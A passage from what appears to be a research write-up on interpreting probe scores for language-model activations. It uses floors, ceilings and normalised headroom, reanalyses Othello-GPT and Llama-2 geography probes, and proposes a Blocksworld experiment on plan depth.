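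For plan depth, the baseline could contain each object's starting place and the most recent actions. The gain would then measure what the activation adds beyond these shortcuts. But the largest possible gain also varies with depth. After one step, most objects are still where they started, so even a perfect record can add little. Comparing gains across depths therefore requires knowing the largest possible gain at each depth.

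### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a stated set of simple inputs O, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input I. For a numerical target T, they are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Each is the share of the variation in T that an ideal predictor could explain from those inputs. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is

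share of headroom recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 0 means the probe does no better than is possible from the simple inputs alone, and a share of 1 means it recovers everything that can be inferred from the full input.

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate xᵢ and its sampling variance σᵢ². The true effects also vary between studies, with a hidden variance τ² that the network must infer from the scatter of the estimates. The best weight for each study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and the probe predicts the logarithm of the total weight. The simple inputs are the reported variances, and the full input adds the estimates.

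Garg then shifted the data so that most of the scatter came from sampling variance rather than real differences between studies.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third, but the share recovered rose slightly. Conditional probing would have been misleading here because, with linear probes, the gain from adding the activation fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Dividing the gain by the headroom was necessary to see that the network still recovered about 95% of what a linear probe could get from the full input.

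Headroom can shrink because the target stops depending on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor, or because the input stops revealing that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. Garg found that the second effect dominated. The scatter of the estimates became too noisy for any network to infer τ² from it.

Even so, the network did worse after the shift compared with an ideal estimator that knows τ². Its error was within 3% of the ideal estimator's before the shift and 2.1 to 2.6 times as large afterwards. Knowing τ² matters less when sampling variance dominates, so not knowing it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The network may have represented the weights about as well as the data allowed but used them badly, which the normalised score wouldn't show because it measures only what a probe can read.

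### How much of an Othello board a probe gets for free

Garg also calculated floors for published probes, including those on Othello-GPT. For Othello-GPT, the simple inputs were summaries of the move list, made without computing which discs change colour. The floor rises as the summary becomes more detailed, as the table shows. Always guessing the most common state is right 46% of the time.

| Simple inputs | Floor, black/white/empty | Floor, mine/yours/empty |
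|---|---|---|
| The square and the move number | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Also whether a recent move was on or near the square | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Also who placed a disc there, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |

A linear probe for whether a square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time. A baseline classifier that used who placed each disc but ignored every later flip was right 80% of the time, so the linear probe's accuracy is not good evidence that the model represents the board. Conditional probing supports this conclusion, since adding the activation to the baseline's inputs lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. A nonlinear probe reached 89%, closing 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

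With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, closing 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. Adding the activation to the simple inputs raised accuracy by 0.18. The results with these labels therefore show that Othello-GPT represents the effects of flips, which can't be worked out from any summary of who placed which disc. Garg drew positions at random from all stages of the game, so the results don't show how the floor changes with the number of moves. It presumably falls, since discs have had more chances to flip later in the game.

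The same reanalysis qualifies the claim that Llama-2 encodes geography. A classifier given only the spelling of place names explained 61% of the variation in their coordinates worldwide, while probes on the 70-billion-parameter model explained 91%. For places in New York City, the classifier explained 33% and the probes 36%, so the New York probes may have picked up little more than borough names and street numbers.

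### When the ceiling stays at one

In a planning task with deterministic rules, the initial state and the actions determine every later state. The highest possible score is therefore 1 at every plan depth, as it is in Othello, so missing information in the input can't explain why scores fall with depth. Missing information could explain the fall if actions had random results, if the environment hid part of the state, or if the opening description no longer fitted in the model's context.

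However, the floor can fall substantially as objects leave their starting places. The following invented example uses the scores from the start of this section.

| | Depth 2 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Floor from the opening description | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Ceiling | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Headroom | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the probe is correct on every unmoved object, it is correct on three quarters of the moved ones at both depths, and its overall score falls only because more objects have moved. Scoring the moved objects separately would test this, much as Kim and Schuster scored the predictable beakers apart from the rest.

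A longer plan can be riskier even if the share stays constant. The probe gets 10% of the facts wrong at depth 2 and 20% at depth 8, and if the model's own record is equally inaccurate, an agent that relies on it will make more mistakes at depth 8. The share also depends on the choice of simple inputs. If adding the last box named with each object raised the floors to 0.70 at depth 2 and 0.60 at depth 8, the shares would become 67% and 50%, again declining with depth. Garg therefore recommends choosing the simple inputs before looking at the probe scores, and reporting results for several increasingly rich sets when no single choice is obvious.

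Shares are unreliable when the floor is close to the ceiling, which is common at shallow depths. With a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 1, a score of 0.97 gives a share of 40% and a score of 0.99 gives 80%. In Garg's reanalysis of probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status, the floors were between 0.92 and 0.98, and the shares ranged from 0.27 down to −1.17. Garg compared the raw scores in that case. Underestimating the floor or the ceiling can also inflate the share.

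### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies uses all the controls together on a task with a changing world state. Blocksworld would suit an experiment that does, since researchers can fine-tune an open model on it and calculate every state exactly.

The experiment would cross four plan depths (2, 4, 8 and 16 actions) with three levels of difficulty (4, 6 and 8 blocks). For each number of blocks, routes of all four lengths would end in the same set of arrangements, so the labels would have the same balance at every depth. The researchers would find each route's starting point by working backwards from its final arrangement. The text would present the route's actions as the plan so far, and the goal would always be four actions further on, so that the distance to the goal would not vary with plan depth.

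One copy of the model would train on plans of up to 8 actions and another on plans of up to 16. Neutral lines such as "inspect block B" would pad every test text to 16 steps, and some of the fine-tuning plans would include such lines so that the model had seen them before. Every text would end with the same neutral line, and the probes would read the activation there so that the latest action couldn't reveal the answer. A second set of texts without neutral lines would show the effect of length.

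A linear probe at every layer would predict what lies beneath each block. The researchers would train one probe for each depth on equal numbers of examples, test it at all four depths, and train another on all depths together. They would score each probe against the true arrangement and against the model's own answers in a copy of the run, and split the results by whether the model later reached the goal. With 1,000 test problems for each combination, a score of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

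The floor would first use only the opening arrangement, then add the two most recent actions. It should not use the last action that moved each block, because that would reveal the answer and leave no room for improvement over the floor.

| Pattern | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The score falls with more blocks, but not with depth when the number of blocks is fixed | harder tasks |
| Neutral lines lower the score as much as real actions do | longer text |
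| The fall begins after 8 actions in the first model and not in the second | model outside its training range |
| The probe from depth 2 fails at depth 16, but the probe trained on all depths works | probe trained on short plans |
| Each depth's own probe works, but probes from other depths and the combined probe do worse | different encoding, or a different layer if the best layer moves |
| F1 falls on ordinary plans, but not when the labels have the same balance | changed label balance |
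| The raw score falls, but the share of headroom recovered does not | a shortcut that works less often |
| The score falls over all plans, but not over successful ones | a fall that selecting successful plans would hide |
| The score falls against the true state, but not against the model's answers | a wrong state, tracked faithfully |
| The share recovered falls at every layer, within the training range, with each depth's own probe and both kinds of label | loss of readable state |

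Several patterns could appear together, and the design would show how much each contributes. Suppose the score in texts without neutral lines falls from 0.90 at depth 2 to 0.70 at depth 16, and padding the depth-2 texts to the length of the depth-16 texts lowers their score to 0.80. Length then accounts for half of the fall, and the other half is still unexplained.
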